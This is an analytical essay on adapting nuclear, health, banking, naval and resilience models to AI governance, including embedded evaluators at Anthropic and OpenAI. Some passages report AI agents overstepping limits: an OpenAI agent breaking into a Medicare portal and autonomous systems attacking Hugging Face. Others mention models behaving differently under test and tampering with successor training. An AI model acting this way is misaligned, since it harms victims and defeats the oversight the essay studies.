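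Sabotage may not work well either. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret bomb programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to bury and scatter its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect under any later agreement.

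Supporters of deterrence through mutual sabotage can fairly say that it doesn't require certainty. A government may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a rival has a one-in-three chance of ruining. They also present mutual sabotage partly as a description of how rivals would behave anyway, which seems right about spying and small cyberattacks. But as a way to keep the peace, it requires two nuclear powers to threaten each other's industry over a threshold that neither can observe.

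### The best case for a state project

American companies are already racing one another, so the arguments against racing don't rule out a state project. A government that took charge of the most advanced work could have four advantages over the companies.

One argument for a government project is security. Companies have to connect their models to millions of customers, and they recruit from all over the world. A government could keep the weights in isolated buildings, vet everyone who entered and use its intelligence agencies to catch spies. Katzke and Futerman reply that such conditions might drive away the best researchers, and that gathering everything in one place would give an enemy a single target. Even Los Alamos had spies, but a government would probably still guard the weights better than most companies do.

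Stronger arguments for a single project are that it would end the domestic race and put one authority in control. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors wouldn't stop with it. The director of the only American project could order six months of tests without losing a customer, and officials would have one place to send an order to stop. But in a crash program against China, the director would be tempted to keep going for the same reason the companies are, except that the competitor would be foreign. The government would also lose the scrutiny of rival companies, which look for faults in each other's models, as Amazon did with Fable.

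The last advantage is public accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can hear complaints, while a company's board answers mainly to its owners. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for this. In 1943 a Senate committee investigating wasteful war spending began asking about the plutonium plant, and the secretary of war persuaded its chairman, Harry Truman, to drop the matter. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president.

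A peacetime project, unlike a wartime one, could publish its budget and admit outside inspectors. But tighter security means fewer people can check what the project is doing. A government that wanted both security and oversight would have to specify in law, before the work began, who outside the project could see everything and who could stop it.

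## How have nuclear and health institutions adapted, and could they do so for AI?

The Manhattan Project lasted less than five years, too short a time to show whether an institution can change. The IAEA and the WHO have lasted for decades, and each rewrote its rules after a serious failure. Defenders of borrowing their models for AI rely on this record. They can fairly complain that critics often base the comparison on an outdated view of the IAEA, which has done more than count declared uranium since the 1990s.

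### Looking for what a state hasn't declared

The IAEA began with modest powers. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts, and its members took until 1968 to add larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. Inspections broadened after the Nonproliferation Treaty but still concentrated on agreed points in buildings that states had declared.

Iraq took advantage of this. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings there. The programme became known after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its sites. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired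 over their heads. The United States had used the same method at Oak Ridge in 1945, and few outside experts expected anyone to revive it.

The agency's first response took less than a year. In February 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could already demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, and could use information from governments' intelligence services. The agency soon tried to use both powers in North Korea. Inspectors wiped surfaces at a plant there with cloths, and the particles they collected suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite pictures pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to see them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the treaty.

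The agency needed a new legal text to gain wider powers, and its board approved one, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, about six years after the discovery in Iraq. The protocol requires states to report activities that counting nuclear material would not reveal, such as fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Analysts check these reports against trade records, satellite images and scientific papers. An AI inspectorate would have to look for hidden data centres in much the same way, and Krawec rated the agency's open-source database as one of its easier tools to copy.

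The protocol's main weakness is that each state decides whether to accept it. The United States signed in 1998 but did not bring its version into force until 2009. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it. It stopped both times as its dispute with Western governments worsened.

In the decade after 1997, opposition groups or foreign intelligence services exposed three large secret projects before inspectors did: an Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, a Libyan centrifuge programme and a Syrian reactor. None of these countries had the protocol in force at the time, so the cases provide little evidence of how well it works. But they suggest that the states with the most to hide are the most likely to stay out of it.

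### From three diseases to any emergency

The WHO's problem was more basic, because before the 2005 reform the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new pneumonia, later named SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, China had no legal duty to report it. A Canadian system that scans the news for signs of disease picked up reports of an unusual outbreak that month, but the WHO could only ask about them. China reported 305 cases on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, a doctor from the region checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests. They carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, and it killed nearly 800 people in all.

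The WHO's members agreed in 1995 to revise the regulations but made little progress over the next eight years. After SARS, they finished the revision in two years and adopted the new text in May 2005. It took effect in June 2007. Part of it gave legal backing to the kind of alerts and travel advice that the WHO had issued during the crisis without clear authority.

The new regulations cover any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin, so nobody has to amend them when a new disease appears. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, and a government must give it a first reply within 24 hours. AI laws could copy the broad definition, because a law that defines reportable incidents by their consequences will stay current longer than one that lists known kinds of attack.

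COVID-19 tested the reform. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a local government website and a disease-tracking service, the kind of sources the new rules let them use. They asked China for confirmation the next day but did not get it until 3 January. The WHO's advisers then split over whether to declare an emergency, and its head waited another week, until 30 January, by which time 18 other countries had cases. The WHO also had no right to send investigators to Wuhan without China's permission.

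The 2005 reform therefore helped the WHO hear about outbreaks, but gave it no power over a government that holds information back. It also relied on every country having laboratories and trained staff. By late 2014, only about a third of members had told the WHO that they met the minimum standard. Ebola had circulated for about three months before anyone identified it, and by late 2014 it had spread through three West African countries.

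### Where peaceful use ends

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, Röhrlich argues that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, thinks critics get this history wrong when they say, as they often do, that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none.

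Nuclear agreements offer good evidence that the line between peaceful and military uses is negotiated and can shift. The Nonproliferation Treaty promised to share the benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. When India tested its first device in 1974, it called the test a peaceful explosion. Hardly any government accepts that category today. Centrifuges are just as ambiguous, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Diplomats chose both limits, neither of which appears in the Nonproliferation Treaty.

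Röhrlich adds that the founders of the nuclear system were as unsure about the future of their technology as officials are about AI now. Several doubted that anyone could stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The instruments that survived were the ones states would agree to, which were often not the most foolproof. Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech partly to claim leadership and make nuclear power respectable, so today's AI companies and governments are not the first to have mixed motives.

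This convincingly answers the claim that a technology with both good and bad uses cannot be controlled. But diplomats could negotiate enrichment percentages with Iran because inspectors can measure enrichment very precisely. Two governments might agree that no public AI model should help someone make a dangerous virus, yet have no reliable way to measure how close a particular model comes to doing so.

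### What today's proposals would keep

In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat nominated by Tonga for UN secretary-general, called for AI to be regulated along nuclear lines. Lrytas reports that she wants the United States and China to agree on the technology's future. She gave few details and described no inspectorate or treaty, so she borrows mainly the nuclear system's urgency.

Rafael Grossi, one of A-Baki's rivals, is director general of the IAEA, the institution that many AI proposals copy. He came second in a Security Council straw poll on 20 November, behind Rebeca Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the council had still not chosen anyone.

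António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, has been more specific than A-Baki. The day after his speech in Barbados, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier models and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports why he looked to older industries. He said people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held the makers to account. He did not specify which body should carry out the work he proposed for AI. The UN already has a forum where every country can discuss AI governance and a scientific panel that supplies common evidence, but neither carries out inspections.

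The fullest recent attempt at adaptation is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper from November. Its plan is purely domestic. It proposes that the government treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, borrowing a different part of its approach to each.

| Part of the framework | Where it comes from | What the original depends on |
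|---|---|---|
| Hazard levels, each with required safeguards | Energy Department nuclear categories and biosafety levels | Known amounts of radioactive material, or expert judgement about a germ |
| Federal examiners stationed inside companies | Nuclear power plants and large banks | Daily access and enough technical skill |
| Testing, disclosure and liability for high-risk military AI | Rules for buying weapons | A customer that can refuse to buy |

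The hazard levels look hardest to adapt. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only close to the source. An operator can work out most of this by adding up the radioactive material in the building. AI has no equivalent calculation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) points out that no agreed way exists to measure a model's ability to escape control, attack computers or help with biological weapons. The framework would cover all three dangers and give federal agencies six months to publish the levels. Anthropic spent more than two years on a similar scale for its own models before it gave up on fixed controls for each future level.

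Biosafety levels are a better guide here because they have always relied on expert judgement. The agencies could also use a separate scale for each danger. The paper recommends that the agencies test the levels against real incidents, which might expose bad levels early.

Resident examiners should transfer to AI more easily, because they don't need a substance to measure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and rotates them after a few years to keep them independent. Under the framework, examiners would have full access to a company's models and buildings while a model was in development, but no say over content or business decisions. They could read internal test results and notice when the company began to cut a safety check to meet a deadline.

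Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, and it had let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection by several weeks. People inspecting AI would face a product that changes faster and, in some cases, a model that behaves better during tests than in normal use.

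Other proposals borrow on a smaller scale. The ATOMIC Act, a bipartisan bill described by Deseret News (2026), would have researchers at the national laboratories test the largest models for nuclear-related risks. An existing nuclear institution would then be working on AI within its main area of expertise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. If an item turns out not to suit AI, a checklist is easier to correct than a treaty.

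### How quickly institutions change

The obvious objection to relying on adaptation is that it may be too slow for AI. States took more than a decade after Hiroshima to set up the IAEA, and six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to agree on the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 700-fold in six years.

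The Chernobyl accident gives defenders a good counterexample. A Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted a convention that requires a country to quickly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it came into force a month later.

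| Failure | New rule | Time to agreement | Time until in force | Fall in compute needed by the time of agreement, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Early notification of accidents | 5 months | 6 months | 1.6-fold |
| SARS | Health regulations of 2005 | 2¼ years | 4⅓ years | 12-fold |
| Iraq's hidden programme | Additional Protocol | 6 years | Varies by state; 2009 for the United States | 700-fold |

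Governments agreed to the Chernobyl convention quickly because it required so little of them. It gave nobody the right to inspect, and it left each government to judge whether its own accident was serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia has never accepted responsibility. Still, a narrow duty to report is useful, and an AI version could probably be ready within the year that Guterres has asked for. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he would start with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Testing and oversight need access to companies, so they are more likely to take longer, as the Additional Protocol did.

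Perry World House (2026), a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate the problem of speed. It argues that military risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that this takes years. It also sees an advantage in private ownership, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Both points are reasonable for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, for example, but they don't help much with models that a company has already published.

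All three reforms in the table also came after the harm. SARS did fairly limited harm, and Iraq never used a nuclear bomb, but the next failure could be worse. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants governments to agree in advance on clear triggers for acting on AI and biological risk, so that they don't have to invent a response during a crisis. Legislators could, for example, give a regulator emergency powers now that it could use only after a defined warning sign, such as a test result above a set limit. That would avoid the months or years of negotiation that followed earlier failures, provided legislators had guessed the right warning sign.

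### What inspectors could not do about Iran

Even a reformed inspectorate depends on others to act on its findings. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium the next year. Iran kept enriching through several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 deal then limited the programme so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

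The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency counts as a significant quantity. On 12 June the agency's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and for months inspectors could not check what had happened to the uranium.

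Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports an "IAEA for AI" and thinks chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he concludes that such an agency would not be enough to prevent a crisis. The IAEA had access to Iran's declared sites, and few people doubted its main findings, but Iran was still bombed. Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see large-scale enrichment but not whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether they had. An AI inspector might likewise monitor the ten largest data centres and never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

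The agency's defenders can reply that inspections gave the world two decades of warning, and that the 2015 deal worked while both sides kept to it. Brundage thinks it plausible that there would have been no war if the deal had survived. The record therefore supports inspections as a way to inform governments that already have some reason to hold back. It is less reassuring for AI, where the warning could be much shorter than a year. Brundage suggests some dangerous changes might take hours or minutes, though others may take months, and nobody knows yet which will matter most.

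The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China, unlike Iran, each have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement could report either of these two leading AI powers but could never get the council to punish that country. The trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose would avoid the veto, but they would be weak against two countries with such large home markets.

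### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

Governments would be trying to adapt these institutions for AI while struggling to maintain the originals. Perry World House blames the failure to extend New START mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. At the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference in May, members could not reach consensus even after the chair cut the draft statement down to the treaty's most basic principles. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, or to pressure it into giving up its programme, have not succeeded. The nuclear powers are responding with more weapons and better defences. France, for example, announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal.

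Perry World House doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three, which weakens the case for copying New START for AI. But the obstacles are wars, mistrust and domestic politics, which would hinder any agreement between these governments, so they don't show that nuclear methods are a poor fit for AI.

The technical side of the nuclear system has held up better than the diplomacy. The IAEA's safeguards agreements stay in force whether or not a review conference succeeds. An AI agency would be safer with similar standing authority, since one that needed a new consensus every five years could be unable to act by now. Perry World House hopes that current interest in AI safety might also help nuclear diplomacy, by giving Washington and Beijing a reason to discuss nuclear risks that they otherwise avoid.

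## Would other models of regulation fit AI better?

Most critics of the nuclear model still want AI governance, and they also borrow their proposals from older fields. Models based on drug regulation, naval agreements or bank examination can fit AI as badly as nuclear inspection if they depend on something AI lacks.

### Rules for each industry

Horowitz and Kahn, writing for AI Frontiers in June 2025, call AI a general-purpose technology and point out that governments already regulate almost every area where it might be used, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing, so they would upgrade those rules instead of founding an "IAEA for AI". Their regulatory models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which all manage things that many states or people can already do. They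 describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere.

American banking is already trying this approach. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of the country's banks, and their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, issued its own framework in November and, Newsroom America reports, told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also thinks examiners have tools they can use now.

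The great strength of this approach is that the regulator knows the business. An examiner who has spent years on lending can tell whether a model is turning down good borrowers, which a general AI inspector would struggle to judge. But the pace of AI development is a problem for sector regulators too. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that banking regulators have signalled that AI moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

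Sector rules also begin too late for some harms. A bank examiner sees a model once a bank uses it, and a medical regulator sees it once somebody puts it in a device. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal one that no customer had bought. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. (Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this work inside companies, so it has an interest in the argument.)

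A sector regulator can sometimes act before a product is sold. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to stop the trial. A similar rule could require a developer to notify a regulator before giving an unreleased model access to the developer's own systems. But this would treat frontier developers as a separate sector and require a new regulator, which Horowitz and Kahn hoped to avoid.

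### Rules for how states behave

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also expect AI to spread, but they propose a diplomatic response. They argue that states can agree on how to use a technology even if they can't keep it from one another. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their countries would not hack companies to steal intellectual property. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion abroad.

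Their naval example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other and required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres. An AI version could require warnings of serious incidents or large training runs. They also want rivals to share safety technology, as they say the United States did with the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They draw on biology for a domestic rule that would require companies to assess an advanced model's risks in a secure facility before selling it.

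Unlike a compute threshold, a rule about conduct doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. The naval agreement has remained in force through several generations of warship and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

But it also helped that a captain could see when the other side's destroyer came too close. Violations of the hacking promise couldn't be observed in the same way, and its record is much weaker. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the promise. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking the promise. Influence operations are more like hacking than like a near-collision, because the target may not notice them and the culprit can deny responsibility. A promise to announce large training runs would be somewhat easier to check, since satellites can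 see big data centres, though not what the chips are doing.

Norms are therefore suited to reducing the risk that two governments will misread each other, but they do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a model. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so states would also have to use domestic law to apply their promises to companies.

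### Defending against misuse after release

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted.

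Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be downstream of the model, at the point where an attacker has to use its answer. They argue that a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. An email provider that sees the same message go to thousands of strangers has a much better chance of telling them apart.

They object to restricting access instead, for two reasons. A policy that relies on keeping capable models away from attackers fails once somebody leaks or publishes one. Restricting access also concentrates power in the few companies and officials who still have access, and leaves everyone else dependent on a handful of systems that may share the same faults.

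Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the case for resilience in November when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call it the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad range of defences and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

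Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the forecast about availability looks sound. Whether defenders can keep up is harder to judge and probably varies by field.

Software is the more hopeful case. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to look for flaws, and one fix can protect every user. On average, software makers have fixed flaws reported by Project Zero in less time than open models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. A maker with early access to the best closed model therefore has some time to fix flaws before open models catch up, unless AI finds them faster than its programmers can fix them. Users then have to install the fix. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix still lost the use of their computers.

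Resilience is much less reliable against biological threats, and could fail badly, because a virus can spread widely before a defence is ready. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, after an extraordinary effort. By then the virus had killed about 1.5 million people. If an AI model helped someone release a new virus, developing a defence might take just as long.

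Supporters of resilience have good reason to want some restrictions on access. Even Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country time, and say the question is what to do with it. Strengthening hospitals and software would be a good use. But the objection about power still holds. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, those partners could repair their systems first, and everyone else had to wait.

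### Examiners inside the company

Bank supervision is another possible model. Federal examiners work year-round at the largest American banks. The law gives them access to a bank's records, and they can order the bank to fix problems they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this precedent when he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on 15 October. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides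 whether a passage falls into one of them.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal report. The terms let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, though it redacted nothing.

In a second, much deeper project, METR used internal training data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August to late October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster,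 is plausible, and it will apply to nearly everything a well-placed examiner finds worth reporting.

METR still told the public something it would not otherwise have known. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version said the speedup had plausibly exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning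 threshold.

OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to what Altman promised.

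| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they can enter | The law | The company agreed | The company agreed, for six weeks |
| What they can see | The bank's records | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What they can publish | Very little, since their reports are confidential | Findings, minus redactions in set categories | Findings on released models, minus redactions that OpenAI requests |
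| Whether they can order changes | Yes | No | No |

The most damaging of Transluce's terms is that it can publish results only on released models. Its staff will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo Research expects some of the gravest risks to come from internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and may publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

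Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay by six people, lasting four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the stay. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

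If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule could easily keep a worried engineer from speaking up. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

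Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies, but its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can decline to renew an agreement after a critical report, while a bank can't do that to its examiners.

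Legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that a congressional watchdog is still worried that the FDIC doesn't have to rotate the managers of its supervisory teams. Governments can also narrow examiners' powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes new federal policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies.

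### Which model suits which harm

| Harm | Best-placed alternative | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals | Resilience | Enough time, especially against biological attack |
| Accidents | Sector rules | A view of faults that several industries share |
| Rivalry between states | Norms of behaviour | A way to check conduct that the other side can't see |
| Loss of control | Examiners inside developers | A legal right to enter and a power to stop the work |

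Misuse often calls for both resilience and sector rules. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and this works whichever AI model the customer used. Making these checks compulsory would regulate the DNA business, much as Horowitz and Kahn recommend, and strengthen a downstream defence.

Sector regulators are the natural choice for handling AI accidents, since they already know what makes an aircraft safe or a loan sound. But one model may serve thousands of banks and hospitals. If an update introduced a fault, each regulator might see only a few odd cases and think them unimportant. Incident reporting modelled on outbreak rules would help someone notice the pattern across sectors.

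Norms would need more support to restrain a serious AI race. A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI won't give it up to keep a promise. Certification modelled on aviation could add a trade penalty, but it would have little effect on the United States or China. Examiners might do more, and Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. But neither government has reason to trust examiners chosen by the other country's companies.

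The Medicare breach is a small example of the loss of control that examiners are meant to catch. An examiner with access to the agent's logs might have helped OpenAI find it sooner. Under terms like Transluce's, the examiner could have reported it to the board's committee but couldn't have published anything about an internal-only model. A law could require examiners to report such a breach directly to a regulator and the victim. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
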